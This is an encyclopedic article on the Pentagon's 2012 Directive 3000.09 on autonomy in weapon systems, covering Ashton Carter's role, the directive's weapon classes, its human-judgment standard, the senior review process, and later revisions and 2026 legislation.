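# Ashton Carter and the 2012 Pentagon Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems (DoD Directive 3000.09)

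## Who was Ashton Carter, and how did the Pentagon come to write the directive?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is a United States policy on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed it on 21 November 2012, and it took effect that day. The fifteen-page directive (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2012) does not ban such weapons. It requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", sets rules for testing, and requires three senior officials to approve certain weapons. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who later worked on its revision, called it "in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapon systems" (FedScoop, *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might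 be in for a revamp*, 2022).

### Carter's career and his term as deputy

The Deputy Secretary is the second-ranking official in the Department of Defense and runs it day to day. In its profile of Carter, the department describes the deputy as its chief operating officer, who oversees the annual budget and more than three million civilian and military staff.

Carter (1954–2022) trained as a physicist. According to the Department of Defense's official biography, *Ashton B. Carter*, he earned degrees in physics and medieval history at Yale and, as a Rhodes Scholar, a doctorate at Oxford in 1979. He taught physics at Oxford and held research posts at Rockefeller University, MIT and the Brookhaven and Fermilab laboratories. He first worked at the Pentagon in 1981, as an analyst in the secretary's office for programme analysis, and returned from 1993 to 1996 as assistant secretary for international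 security policy. He later held a chair at Harvard's Kennedy School.

In April 2009 Carter became Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, which made him the department's chief weapons buyer. Under the directive, the holder of that post is one of the three officials who must approve the weapons that need special review.

The Senate confirmed Carter as deputy secretary of defense on 23 September 2011. *Carter Takes Office as Deputy Defense Secretary* (Parrish, 2011), a Pentagon news story dated 5 October, places his swearing-in on that morning, but his official biography gives 6 October. He succeeded William Lynn and stayed until 3 December 2013, serving under Leon Panetta and, from February 2013, Chuck Hagel. Much of his work concerned money, above all the "sequester", a set of automatic spending cuts that reached the Pentagon in March 2013. In 2012 he also set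 up the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for weapons the services already own. He returned to the Pentagon as Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017.

### What a directive binds

A DoD directive is an order from the department's leaders to the rest of the department. Directive 3000.09 binds the secretary's office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, which run operations, and the defence agencies. It covers a weapon's design, purchase, testing, fielding (issuing the finished weapon to units) and use in combat.

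The directive is Defense Department policy, not a statute passed by Congress, and it places no direct duty on manufacturers or foreign governments. It affects companies through their customer, the Pentagon, because the heads of the military services and defense agencies may support only weapons that conform to it.

The department can also withdraw the directive. The 2012 text was set to expire on 21 November 2022 unless officials reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. They updated it in 2017, with little change to the language. In January 2023 a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a new version that "reissues and cancels" Carter's, according to the header in an annotated copy in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* by Paul Scharre (2023), the original's lead drafter. Presidents can also intervene, as Donald Trump did on 5 June 2026, when he signed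 a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews of it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

### The three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. Its glossary defines "target selection" as the determination that forces are to engage a particular target or a specific group of targets.

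A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has chosen. The weapon may still automatically find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as a person decides which targets to attack.

The American anti-radar missile carried by Navy F-18s is a weapon of this kind. Scharre explained how it works in a 2018 Carnegie Council talk, *Army of None*. The pilot knows that an enemy radar is transmitting and launches the missile at it. The missile's own sensor then detects the radar and guides the missile to it. Nobody can call the missile back, but it can do little except hit the radar the pilot intended.

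Homing missiles of this sort were hard for the drafters to classify because a seeker that switches on after launch will home in on whatever it detects. The directive counts fire-and-forget munitions as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the only targets within the seeker's view when it activates are the ones a person selected. The label therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the missile, and the same missile fired carelessly into a crowded sea lane would have a much weaker claim to it.

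An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A **human-supervised autonomous weapon system** is one designed to also let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions.

The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on US Navy ships, was in service in 2012 and fits the definition of a supervised weapon. A person usually decides when it fires. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, they can switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which it shoots at anything whose altitude, speed and radar signature match set criteria. The Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot air-defence batteries have comparable modes. In the interview *What degree of human involvement should there be* (Sauer and Scharre, 2021), Scharre put the number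 of countries with supervised defences like these at thirty or more.

In 2012, at least one weapon outside the United States could select and attack targets with no supervision. Israel's Harpy is a one-way drone that searches for and attacks radars. It can search over hundreds of kilometres and loiter for up to two and a half hours, and the people who launch it need only suspect that radars are somewhere in the area. Israel had transferred it to Turkey, China, India and South Korea. The US Navy had a similar weapon in the 1980s, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that flew over the horizon and then followed a search pattern to look for Soviet ships, but retired it in the 1990s.

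The best evidence about the American arsenal of 2012 comes from Frank Kendall, who succeeded Carter as chief weapons buyer. "We haven't had anything that was even remotely close to autonomously lethal," Kendall told Scharre in *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons. The word "lethal" matters because the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also includes equipment that does no physical damage. Scharre counts systems that jam enemy radars among the autonomous weapons already in wide use. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines, which go off without anyone choosing the victim.

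Even senior officials did not always distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons as the directive's glossary does. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, told Scharre that the United States had possessed a lethal autonomous weapon since 1945, citing the Bat, a radar-guided anti-ship bomb. Under the directive, the Bat is semi-autonomous because, by Work's own description, the crew of a patrol aircraft had found a Japanese destroyer and knew it was hostile before they released the bomb.

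Britain's Brimstone missile is close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. In one mode, a pilot can fire several Brimstones at a group of tanks inside a marked area, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Scharre still classes the Brimstone as semi-autonomous because it cannot loiter, so the shot is wasted if the pilot does not already know that tanks are there. A drone that patrolled the area with the same seeker and software would be an autonomous weapon, because it could search for longer and the person launching it would not need to know as much beforehand.

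### Why the Pentagon wanted a policy

Armed forces had used automatic defences since the 1980s without a directive of this kind, but drones created pressure for one. A remotely piloted aircraft depends on a radio link, which a capable enemy can jam. Designers must therefore decide in advance whether an aircraft that loses its link will fly home, keep taking pictures, strike targets that a commander has already approved, or attack new targets it finds. In his 2018 talk, Scharre said that armed forces will have to write this choice into the aircraft's code.

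Drones also weakened an old practical objection to weapons that search for their own targets. Navy people familiar with the anti-ship Tomahawk had asked Scharre why anyone would launch an expensive missile, one of only a few on board, without knowing where the enemy ships were. Unlike a missile, a drone can return if it finds no target.

Pentagon planners had anticipated the question of whether machines should be allowed to make lethal decisions, but they had left it open. Under the Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, machines could be given that authority only after political and military leaders had resolved the legal and ethical questions. In its 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems, the department expected people to keep making those decisions for the foreseeable future. Both documents were forecasts and statements of intent, so an engineer with a design for a more autonomous weapon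 could not learn from them whether the department would allow it, or whom to ask.

Meanwhile the department's own advisers wanted it to make more use of autonomy. The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, had set up a task force on the subject under Robin Murphy and James Shields. Murphy and Shields (2012) list its instructions in a June briefing, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*. They included looking for missed opportunities in the services' plans and for "more aggressive application of autonomy".

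The Defense Science Board sent its final report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), to the under secretary for acquisition, Carter's former post, on 19 July 2012. The task force had finished gathering information in October 2011, the month Carter left that post, so the study was very probably under way while he still held it.

The task force's main finding was that "autonomy technology is being underutilized", even though automatic take-off and landing, route-following and return to base after a lost signal all worked. It blamed poor design, weak coordination of research between the services, and commanders' haste in sending unmanned systems to war without enough training or support. It also found that operators did not trust the machines to behave as intended. It proposed a joint research programme, test methods suited to autonomous systems, software that engineers could upgrade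 without building a new vehicle, and closer intelligence work on what adversaries were developing, among other remedies. When the report became public, the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) pointed out that the Board used "autonomy" to mean the automation of particular functions within programmed limits, not computers that act beyond control.

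It is hard to establish how much of the task force's advice went into the directive. The directive is mainly about who may decide to use force, and none of the recommendations in the co-chairs' covering memorandum deals with that. The two documents are similar on testing. The task force wanted the acquisition under secretary to create new ways of testing autonomous systems, and the directive has that official oversee the development of such methods. The directive also requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody planned and that appears only in complicated real conditions.

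The definitions are also similar. The task force rejected the popular scales that grade machines by "levels of autonomy" because they focus on the computer rather than on how it shares work with its operator. The directive has no such scale either. But Scharre himself holds the same view, and told Sauer that drawing distinctions by machine intelligence is "largely a fruitless exercise". The directive's eight references are all the department's own rules and do not include the Board's report. The report is therefore better evidence of what worried Pentagon officials in 2012 than of where the directive's wording came from.

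The directive's official purpose is narrower than the debate around it. Besides assigning responsibilities, it aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The glossary lists many possible causes of failure, including coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and enemy tampering with the supply chain. It gives no real accident as an example, and the directive does not mention the obvious candidates, the 2003 shootdowns in which Patriot batteries in the Iraq war destroyed a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew.

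According to Scharre's book, the policy also served to reassure developers. They could build weapons that used autonomy in established ways under the ordinary purchasing rules, and only new uses would go to senior officials. That permission was probably as important to the department as the restrictions, because its advisers had just complained of too little autonomy.

### The working group

Scharre had served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan before he joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense as a civilian policy analyst. He worked there from 2008 to 2013, according to Just Security's *Paul Scharre*, and his work led to the department's first policies on autonomous weapons and on directed-energy weapons such as lasers. He states in his book that he led the working group that drafted the directive, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Paul Scharre Bio*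 (2023) repeats this.

The first page of the group's text lists the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy as the issuer. That office was also to oversee the policy and review its guidance as technology and military needs changed. The acquisition office, which buys the weapons and had received the Science Board's report, oversaw testing and had one of the three votes on new systems, but it did not oversee the policy itself.

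Little is on record about the drafting. Scharre writes that he has been "inside the debate on lethal autonomy since 2008", so his own work could not have begun before then. In his chapter on the directive, he explains its categories and reports long interviews with Kendall and Work about how they would apply it, but he does not list the group's members, say how long they took, or describe what they argued over.

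Scharre said in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that the directive "lays out this process" for reviewing weapons but does not settle the department's policy on autonomy and human control. His remark gives a hint of where the group's agreement ended, but he did not say whether the group had tried to write such a policy and failed or had deliberately left it for later.

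Carter's personal role is even less clear. He signed the directive, but that is weak evidence of close involvement, because every DoD directive needs the signature of the secretary or the deputy, and papers of this kind normally went to Carter for final approval. He was a physicist and had spent two and a half years buying weapons, so he had the background to take an interest. But Scharre's chapter on the policy does not mention him. Press accounts that credit Carter with issuing the first American policy on autonomous weapons are right that he authorized it, but they do not establish whether he helped write it.

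### Was the directive a reply to Human Rights Watch?

On 19 November 2012, two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The timing could make the directive look like the Pentagon's response.

That is very unlikely, given the review a directive must go through. Pentagon procedure requires the drafters to circulate a directive for comment to the offices it affects, and to obtain a legal review, before it reaches the deputy secretary. This one assigns duties to ten sets of officials, among them the chief information officer, the general counsel, the director of operational testing and the commanders of the combatant commands. No office could have drafted its fifteen pages of definitions and test requirements and taken them through that process in two days.

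The most recent entry in the directive's reference list is a department instruction of 26 September 2012, eight weeks before the signing, so somebody was still working on the draft after that day. The wording could in theory have changed late, but the text does not mention Human Rights Watch or a proposed ban.

Neither the directive nor Scharre's chapter on it contains any evidence that a critical report in the newspapers affected when the directive was signed. Such a report might have prompted the signature, since a finished draft can wait for weeks on a deputy secretary's desk.

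## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require?

Paragraph 4.a of the directive requires the people who design and buy a weapon to make sure it allows for human judgment. It does not require a person to approve each strike.

Paragraph 4.a names commanders as well as operators, so it covers people who may not fire the weapon themselves. A ship's captain who orders the Phalanx gun into automatic mode has judged that missiles are coming and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. On a natural reading of 4.a, that captain has exercised judgment over the use of force, even though nobody chose which individual missiles to shoot at. An officer who sets a weapon's search area, time limit and type of target before launch can also meet the standard.

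The directive does not specify how much human judgment is enough or set a minimum. Its glossary defines thirteen terms, including "operator" and "regression testing", but not "appropriate" or "judgment". The plural "levels" implies that the amount varies from case to case.

### What the weapon must be able to do

Most of the standard's practical content is in the detailed requirements under that sentence. A weapon must work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Such adversaries change tactics after seeing the weapon, for instance by putting out decoys, so hitting cooperative targets on a test range is not enough. The directive does not set a pass mark, such as a maximum error rate.

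The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further human input before continuing. A drone with a jammed radio link cannot request input, so it has to stop. A commander who wanted a radar-hunting drone like Israel's Harpy to suppress enemy radars for only twenty minutes, while a raid passed, would need a version that ended its mission after that time.

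The 2012 text has no matching geographic limit. The Pentagon added one later, and the current version, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), requires weapons to operate within a "timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what their users intended. Under Carter's version, a weapon could stay within its time limit and still travel far from where its commander intended.

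Designers must also minimize failures that could cause an unintended engagement or let an unauthorized person take control. Unintended engagements include attacks on the right target that do more collateral damage than the law of war, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent allow. Safety catches, anti-tamper devices and protection against hacking must be proportionate to the harm a failure could cause, so a long-range missile needs more of them than a radar jammer.

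The controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators", report the system's status and come with clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The same rule covers fire-and-forget missiles, many of which cannot be recalled in flight, so "deactivate" cannot always mean recall. Only human-supervised weapons must, by definition, let operators stop an engagement.

Enclosure 2 requires engineers to test any software change made after a weapon has passed its initial operational test, to check that critical safety features still work. They run regression tests, which look for faults that a change has caused in parts that used to work. They must also look for new "operating states" and new routes between states. Suppose a gun can be in standby, search, track or fire, and can reach "fire" only from "track". If a patch accidentally lets it go straight from "search" to "fire",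 the gun has no new state but has lost a safety step, and the test should reveal that. Any new state needs its own testing, and if the routes between states change, the director of operational testing may order a new trial of the whole weapon.

That method suits software whose states engineers can list, but it is harder to apply to systems that learn from data, because such a system's behavior can change without adding a new state to the list. Carter's text does not mention machine learning or artificial intelligence. The Congressional Research Service reads the current directive as requiring new tests when machine learning alters a weapon's operating state. The 2012 wording, "any further changes to the system", supports the same reading.

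### The duty on users

Paragraph 4.a requires only that a weapon allow judgment, so someone could still use a fully compliant weapon thoughtlessly. Under paragraph 4.b, anyone who authorizes, directs or carries out the use of such a weapon must act "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. A commander who fired a well-designed homing missile into a harbor full of fishing boats could breach 4.b even if the missile met every requirement in 4.a.

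The directive also leaves "appropriate" care undefined, but this duty is more specific because the law of war already requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh the civilian harm they expect. The directive links the requirements for judgment and care through training, since the military services must certify that operators have learned to exercise appropriate judgment and to use the weapons with care.

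### When has a person selected the target?

The glossary defines target selection as a "determination", so selection is a decision. A machine that detects a ship, tracks it and identifies its type has not selected it. Under this definition, the person making the decision need not see the target at impact or keep any link with the weapon after launch.

This explains why fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous. Suppose a crew finds an enemy ship and fires a missile whose seeker switches on ten minutes later. At 30 knots the ship can move five nautical miles in that time, so the crew must consider what else might be within five miles of its last position. If the seeker is likely to find only that ship, the crew's decision before launch still determines what the missile hits. After an hour's flight the ship could be anywhere within 30 miles, an area 36 times as large, and the crew's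 decision has much less influence over what the missile hits. The directive sets no minimum probability that the seeker will pick the intended target.

The legal scholar Dan Saxon thinks the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is fading. His *A human touch* (2016) cites the American long-range anti-ship missile, which can fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. The United States classes the missile as semi-autonomous, which can be correct under the directive's glossary if the crew chose a particular ship or group of ships beforehand. The classification therefore depends on what the crew knew and intended, which an outsider cannot establish by inspecting the missile.

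The directive is also harder to apply to groups of targets. Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The current directive gives examples of a target group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but the 2012 glossary gives none. The safer reading of Carter's text is that the drones should stop or ask for human approval, because the commander selected a formation, and a drone searching the woods for single tanks has to decide for itself which ones belonged to that formation.

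### What officials have said "appropriate" means

The US government gave its fullest public explanation of the phrase in August 2018, in a paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and rejected any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". It said the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations, and even between functions of the same weapon. The American mission to the UN had made a similar point in 2016.

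The Research Service adds that human judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. That fits the 2012 wording, but the US government gave this explanation years later, while defending its policy in negotiations. The explanation also makes the standard hard to fail, because a flexible term can justify close supervision of one weapon and almost none of another. Neither the directive nor the explanation provides a method for deciding how much supervision a given weapon needs.

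Carter promised more than his directive requires. As Secretary of Defense in September 2016, he told reporters that there would never be true autonomy in the use of force, because human beings would be in the loop. "In the loop" usually means that a person chooses each target or target group. The directive does not use the phrase, and it allows crews to leave defensive guns in automatic mode and senior officials to approve other autonomous weapons. Carter may still have been accurately describing what he expected American forces to do.

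Carter's 2022 essay in *Daedalus* was closer to the approach of paragraph 4.a. He treated the ethics of military AI largely as an engineering problem, and argued that designers could build moral safeguards into algorithms, data and applications. He did not accept the technology's novelty or complexity as an excuse for immoral results.

### Will faster machines make the standard meaningless?

Saxon argues that the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard will eventually become "ineffective and irrelevant" as autonomous technology gets faster. Armed forces will feel pressure to use that speed for military advantage, because a commander whose weapons must wait for human judgment will lose to an opponent whose weapons do not.

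The directive never tied human judgment to the moment of firing. In 2012, the Phalanx was already too fast for a person to approve each shot, and its crews exercised judgment by deciding when to turn on the automatic mode. With faster weapons, people would make more of their decisions during planning, testing and setting limits, all of which the directive covers. Its requirement to stop an engagement that runs past its intended time works however fast the weapon is.

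That reply rescues the wording, but the earlier people decide, the less they know about what the weapon will encounter. If attacks can come at any second, commanders will also be tempted to leave automatic modes on for weeks, and the single decision to switch them on will have to count as judgment over everything that follows. Because the directive sets no minimum, an official could call even that "appropriate". Saxon's prediction is therefore plausible for the phrase itself, but too strong for the testing and interface rules, which would still bind designers. Saxon compares the standard with "coactive design", a method in which engineers plan a task around the ways people and machines depend on each other. Designers using that method would at least have to specify what the person contributes.

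### Software that proposes targets

A newer difficulty comes from programs that, before anyone fires a weapon, combine reports from many sensors, suggest targets and recommend how to attack them. The issue drew public attention in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

The 2012 glossary lists "cueing potential targets to human operators" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do, so a program that only suggests targets does not count as selecting them, as long as a person decides. But the glossary does not define "weapon system", and it is unclear whether the directive covers headquarters software that is not part of a particular weapon. Just Security finds the same uncertainty in the current version and recommends clearer definitions but not a complete rewrite.

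Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a larger change in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under their proposal, any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention would count as an autonomous weapon, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one. They point out that the directive's definition is already based on function, and that people misread it as a definition of drones and missiles.

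Their change would cover software that orders strikes by itself, but it would do less about software that proposes strikes to a hurried officer. If a program puts up a new target every few seconds and the officer accepts each one, the officer has formally made every selection. The most useful part of Carter's text here is the requirement that controls enable operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions in engaging targets". If the directive applies to such software at all, a screen with a target number and an "approve" button would probably not meet that requirement.

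### The attempt to write the phrase into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for an annual defense bill that would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The phrase "has lacked a clear definition" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), and the committee tried to supply one. It drew largely on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and partly on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly.

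Under the committee's text, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Pentagon would have to ensure "to the maximum extent practicable" that:

- operators can supervise the weapon, and can step in or end its use of force at every stage;
- people can take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it;
- operators receive enough information about its status and "decision logic" to understand and control it;
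- the system keeps records of target selection and operator actions for later review.

These requirements are more specific than anything in Carter's 4.a, but the first two apply only "when appropriate given system design". A missile designed without a radio link might be exempt from those two.

The bill also divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels. A weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The levels determine how fully the testing rules apply, but they do not specify how much judgment a person must exercise over a Level 2 weapon.

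The U.S. Senate bill's definition may loosen the 2012 rule. Under the bill, a weapon would not count as autonomous solely because it homes in on "a target class" that an operator designated before or at launch. Carter's directive lets semi-autonomous weapons engage only individual targets or specific groups. Tanks in general are a class, while the tanks on a particular road are a group, so a missile sent to find any tank could count as autonomous under the directive but not under the bill.

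The bill covers more targeting software than the 2012 directive does. It applies to AI that helps validate a target, decide whether to engage it, or calculate how to attack it, as long as the attack is lethal. Its sponsors describe the whole section as temporary, to last until the technology needs "less direct oversight".

The bill moved slowly after the committee vote. At the start of September, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was a 27 July motion to take the bill up on the Senate floor. Congress was still working on the year's defense bill on 22 October, when Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include safeguards in it.

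## Which weapons needed senior review, and how did the review work?

Some weapons need no senior review because the directive does not apply to them at all. In paragraph 2.b, the Department of Defense leaves out:

- autonomous and semi-autonomous systems for operations in cyberspace;
- unmanned platforms that carry no weapons, such as surveillance drones;
- unguided munitions;
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire;
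- mines;
- unexploded ordnance.

None of the directive's rules, including the human judgment standard, applies to these items. The directive does not explain the exclusions, though some of the reasons are easy to guess. An unguided shell does not select a target, and a person steers a wire-guided missile all the way to its target. Cyber weapons and mines are harder to explain this way, because both can strike without a person choosing the victim. An unarmed drone loses its exclusion once someone arms it.

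### The three exempt categories

The approval process for weapons the directive covers depends on how the department intends to use them. A weapon whose intended use fits paragraph 4.c.(1), 4.c.(2) or 4.c.(3) needs only the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. For any other use, paragraph 4.d also requires three senior officials to approve the weapon, a step that officials later named the "senior review". Weapons exempt from this review must still meet the design, testing and training rules in paragraph 4.a.

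Paragraph 4.c.(1) exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, from senior review. They may use any kind of force, lethal or not. To qualify, weapons on unmanned platforms must also not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected if communications degrade or fail.

Paragraph 4.c.(2) exempts human-supervised autonomous weapons from senior review, but only for "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle one by one. The weapon must protect either a fixed installation with people in it or the crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft that carries it. It may not select humans as targets.

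Paragraph 4.c.(3) exempts autonomous weapons, supervised or not, from senior review when they use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Its example is "some forms of electronic attack", such as jamming.

These exemptions depend on intended use, so the same hardware can be exempt in one place and not in another. A Phalanx gun is exempt when it defends the crewed destroyer that carries it, but it would need senior review on an uncrewed boat because it would have no crew to defend. Enclosure 4 therefore forbids combatant commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval under 4.d.

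### Six weapons under the 2012 text

| Weapon | Deciding paragraph | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a tank the crew has chosen | 4.c.(1) | No |
| Ship's supervised gun, used against incoming missiles | 4.c.(2)(b) | No |
| Base sentry gun that selects people as targets | 4.d, because 4.c.(2) rules out human targets | Yes |
| Armed drone that picks a new target after losing its link | 4.d, because the drone fails the lost-link condition in 4.c.(1) | Yes |
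| Munition that searches an area for radars and strikes them | 4.d, because no exemption covers this use of kinetic force | Yes |
| Jammer that selects enemy equipment by itself | 4.c.(3) | No |

The sentry gun needs senior review even if a guard supervises it. Replacing it with a non-lethal weapon would not avoid the review, because 4.c.(3) covers only force against equipment. The gun would be exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon if a guard chose each person it fired at. A supervised gun that shot down rockets aimed at the base would also be exempt, under 4.c.(2)(a).

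Whether the drone could be approved depends on how the lost-link condition is read. The three officials could approve it, because 4.d sends them any weapon that falls outside the 4.c policies, even though the condition's wording, "must be designed such that", sounds like a flat ban. A drone that lost its link and then struck a target its operator had already selected would not need their approval.

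Radar-hunting munitions such as Israel's Harpy are the easiest weapons to misclassify. They are not exempt under 4.c.(3), which covers only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, because an exploding warhead is kinetic. The confusion arises because 4.c.(3) exempts some electronic attack, and the glossary's definition of electronic attack includes "antiradiation weapons", which home in on radar signals. Adding a human supervisor would not exempt them either, because the exemption for supervised weapons is limited to local defense, which does not include searching enemy territory for radars.

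If an operator chose the jammer's targets, it would still be exempt, but under 4.c.(1). The text does not address jamming that kills people indirectly, for example by making an aircraft crash.

### The two approvals

The three officials are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. The service or agency that wants the weapon must get approval from all three before formal development and again before fielding.

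They must check five things at the first stage and six at the second.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | The weapon, training and doctrine have demonstrated that they allow it, along with careful and lawful use |
| Time limits | The weapon finishes within the intended time, or stops or asks for human input | No separate check |
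| Safeguards | The design minimizes the likelihood or consequences of failures and hijacking | Sufficient safeguards are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests assess performance and reliability under those conditions |
| Training | No separate check | Training and doctrine are adequate, and operators and commanders use them |
| Controls | No separate check | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
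| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The first review comes before the department commits to developing the weapon and mostly covers designs and plans. By the second review, officials should have test results. Testing must be "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement, which leaves the three officials to decide how much evidence a dangerous weapon needs.

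The 2012 text does not define "formal development" or "fielding", and it does not name an office to receive applications. Scharre, who led the drafting, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), his annotated copy of the later version, that it "wasn't clear how to start that process" or even where to ask whether a weapon needed review.

### The waiver

As Deputy Secretary of Defense, Carter could waive the review. Under Enclosure 3, the three reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver "in cases of urgent military operational need". The text joins the three with "and", which suggests that all of them must support the request.

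The Deputy Secretary could not waive the legal review, so Scharre slightly overstates the 2012 waiver when he describes it as an "escape clause" from the entire approval process. The waiver also applied only to the review requirements in Enclosure 3, so a weapon that received one still had to meet the general rules on design, testing and careful use. But the directive set no time limit for a waiver and did not require anyone to tell Congress or the public.

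### Did any weapon go through the review?

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo the Senior Review", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. In 2022 Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told an audience in Washington that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, FedScoop reported.

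Officials then became less open. In January 2023 the Pentagon told campaigners against autonomous weapons that it could not comment on specific weapons, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. In August a senior defense official told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", and added that the details were "not unclassified". The remark could mean that a weapon was under review or only that the department was starting to use its new procedures. When DefenseScoop published its article that October, the department still refused to discuss which weapons had been reviewed and gave no reason.

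There is no public record of a named weapon passing or failing the review. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. That June, DefenseScoop still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive.

Breaking Defense gave two possible explanations for the 2019 statement: no program had the features that trigger a review, or the Deputy Secretary had issued waivers. The first explanation has better support. Kendall's post gave him one of the three votes, and the officials could hardly have requested a waiver without him, so his statement that the Pentagon had nothing close to a lethal autonomous weapon is evidence that no lethal weapon received a review or a waiver during his time in office. Many of the most advanced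 programs were also at too early a stage to need review. Breaking Defense noted in 2023 that the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's uncrewed ships were still experimental, and the directive does not require approval for experiments that come before formal development.

Design teams also had good reason to stay within the exemptions, because they could avoid two rounds of approval by having a person choose the target or by limiting a weapon to defending its own ship. This explanation is hard to separate from the one that no weapon qualified for review, since a weapon redesigned to avoid review would not qualify either.

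According to Scharre, the purchasing system did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed senior review. A program office could therefore have wrongly decided that its weapon was semi-autonomous without any senior official noticing. No such case is known, but the 2019 statement does not rule one out, because it covers only weapons that somebody had identified as needing review.

The most likely reason for the absence of reviews is that few American programs came close to needing one before 2022, and those that did had reasons to stay within the exemptions. Waivers could also explain it, but there is no public evidence of any. The absence is therefore weak evidence of how strict the three officials would have been.

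### The 2017 edit and the 2023 reissue

Officials first changed Carter's text on 8 May 2017. The Department of Defense described the changes as administrative updates to titles and references, and the exemptions, the two approvals and the waiver did stay the same. But the edit also removed the clause that would have made the directive expire in November 2022. The department instead reissued the directive in 2023 because of a general rule, which Horowitz told reporters requires it to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

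The new version of the directive, which took effect on 25 January 2023, still requires two approvals by three officials, but some of the officials changed. The Department of Defense had split its acquisition post in two in 2018, so the under secretary for research and engineering now takes part in the approval before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes part in the one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who replaced the Chairman in this role, take part in both.

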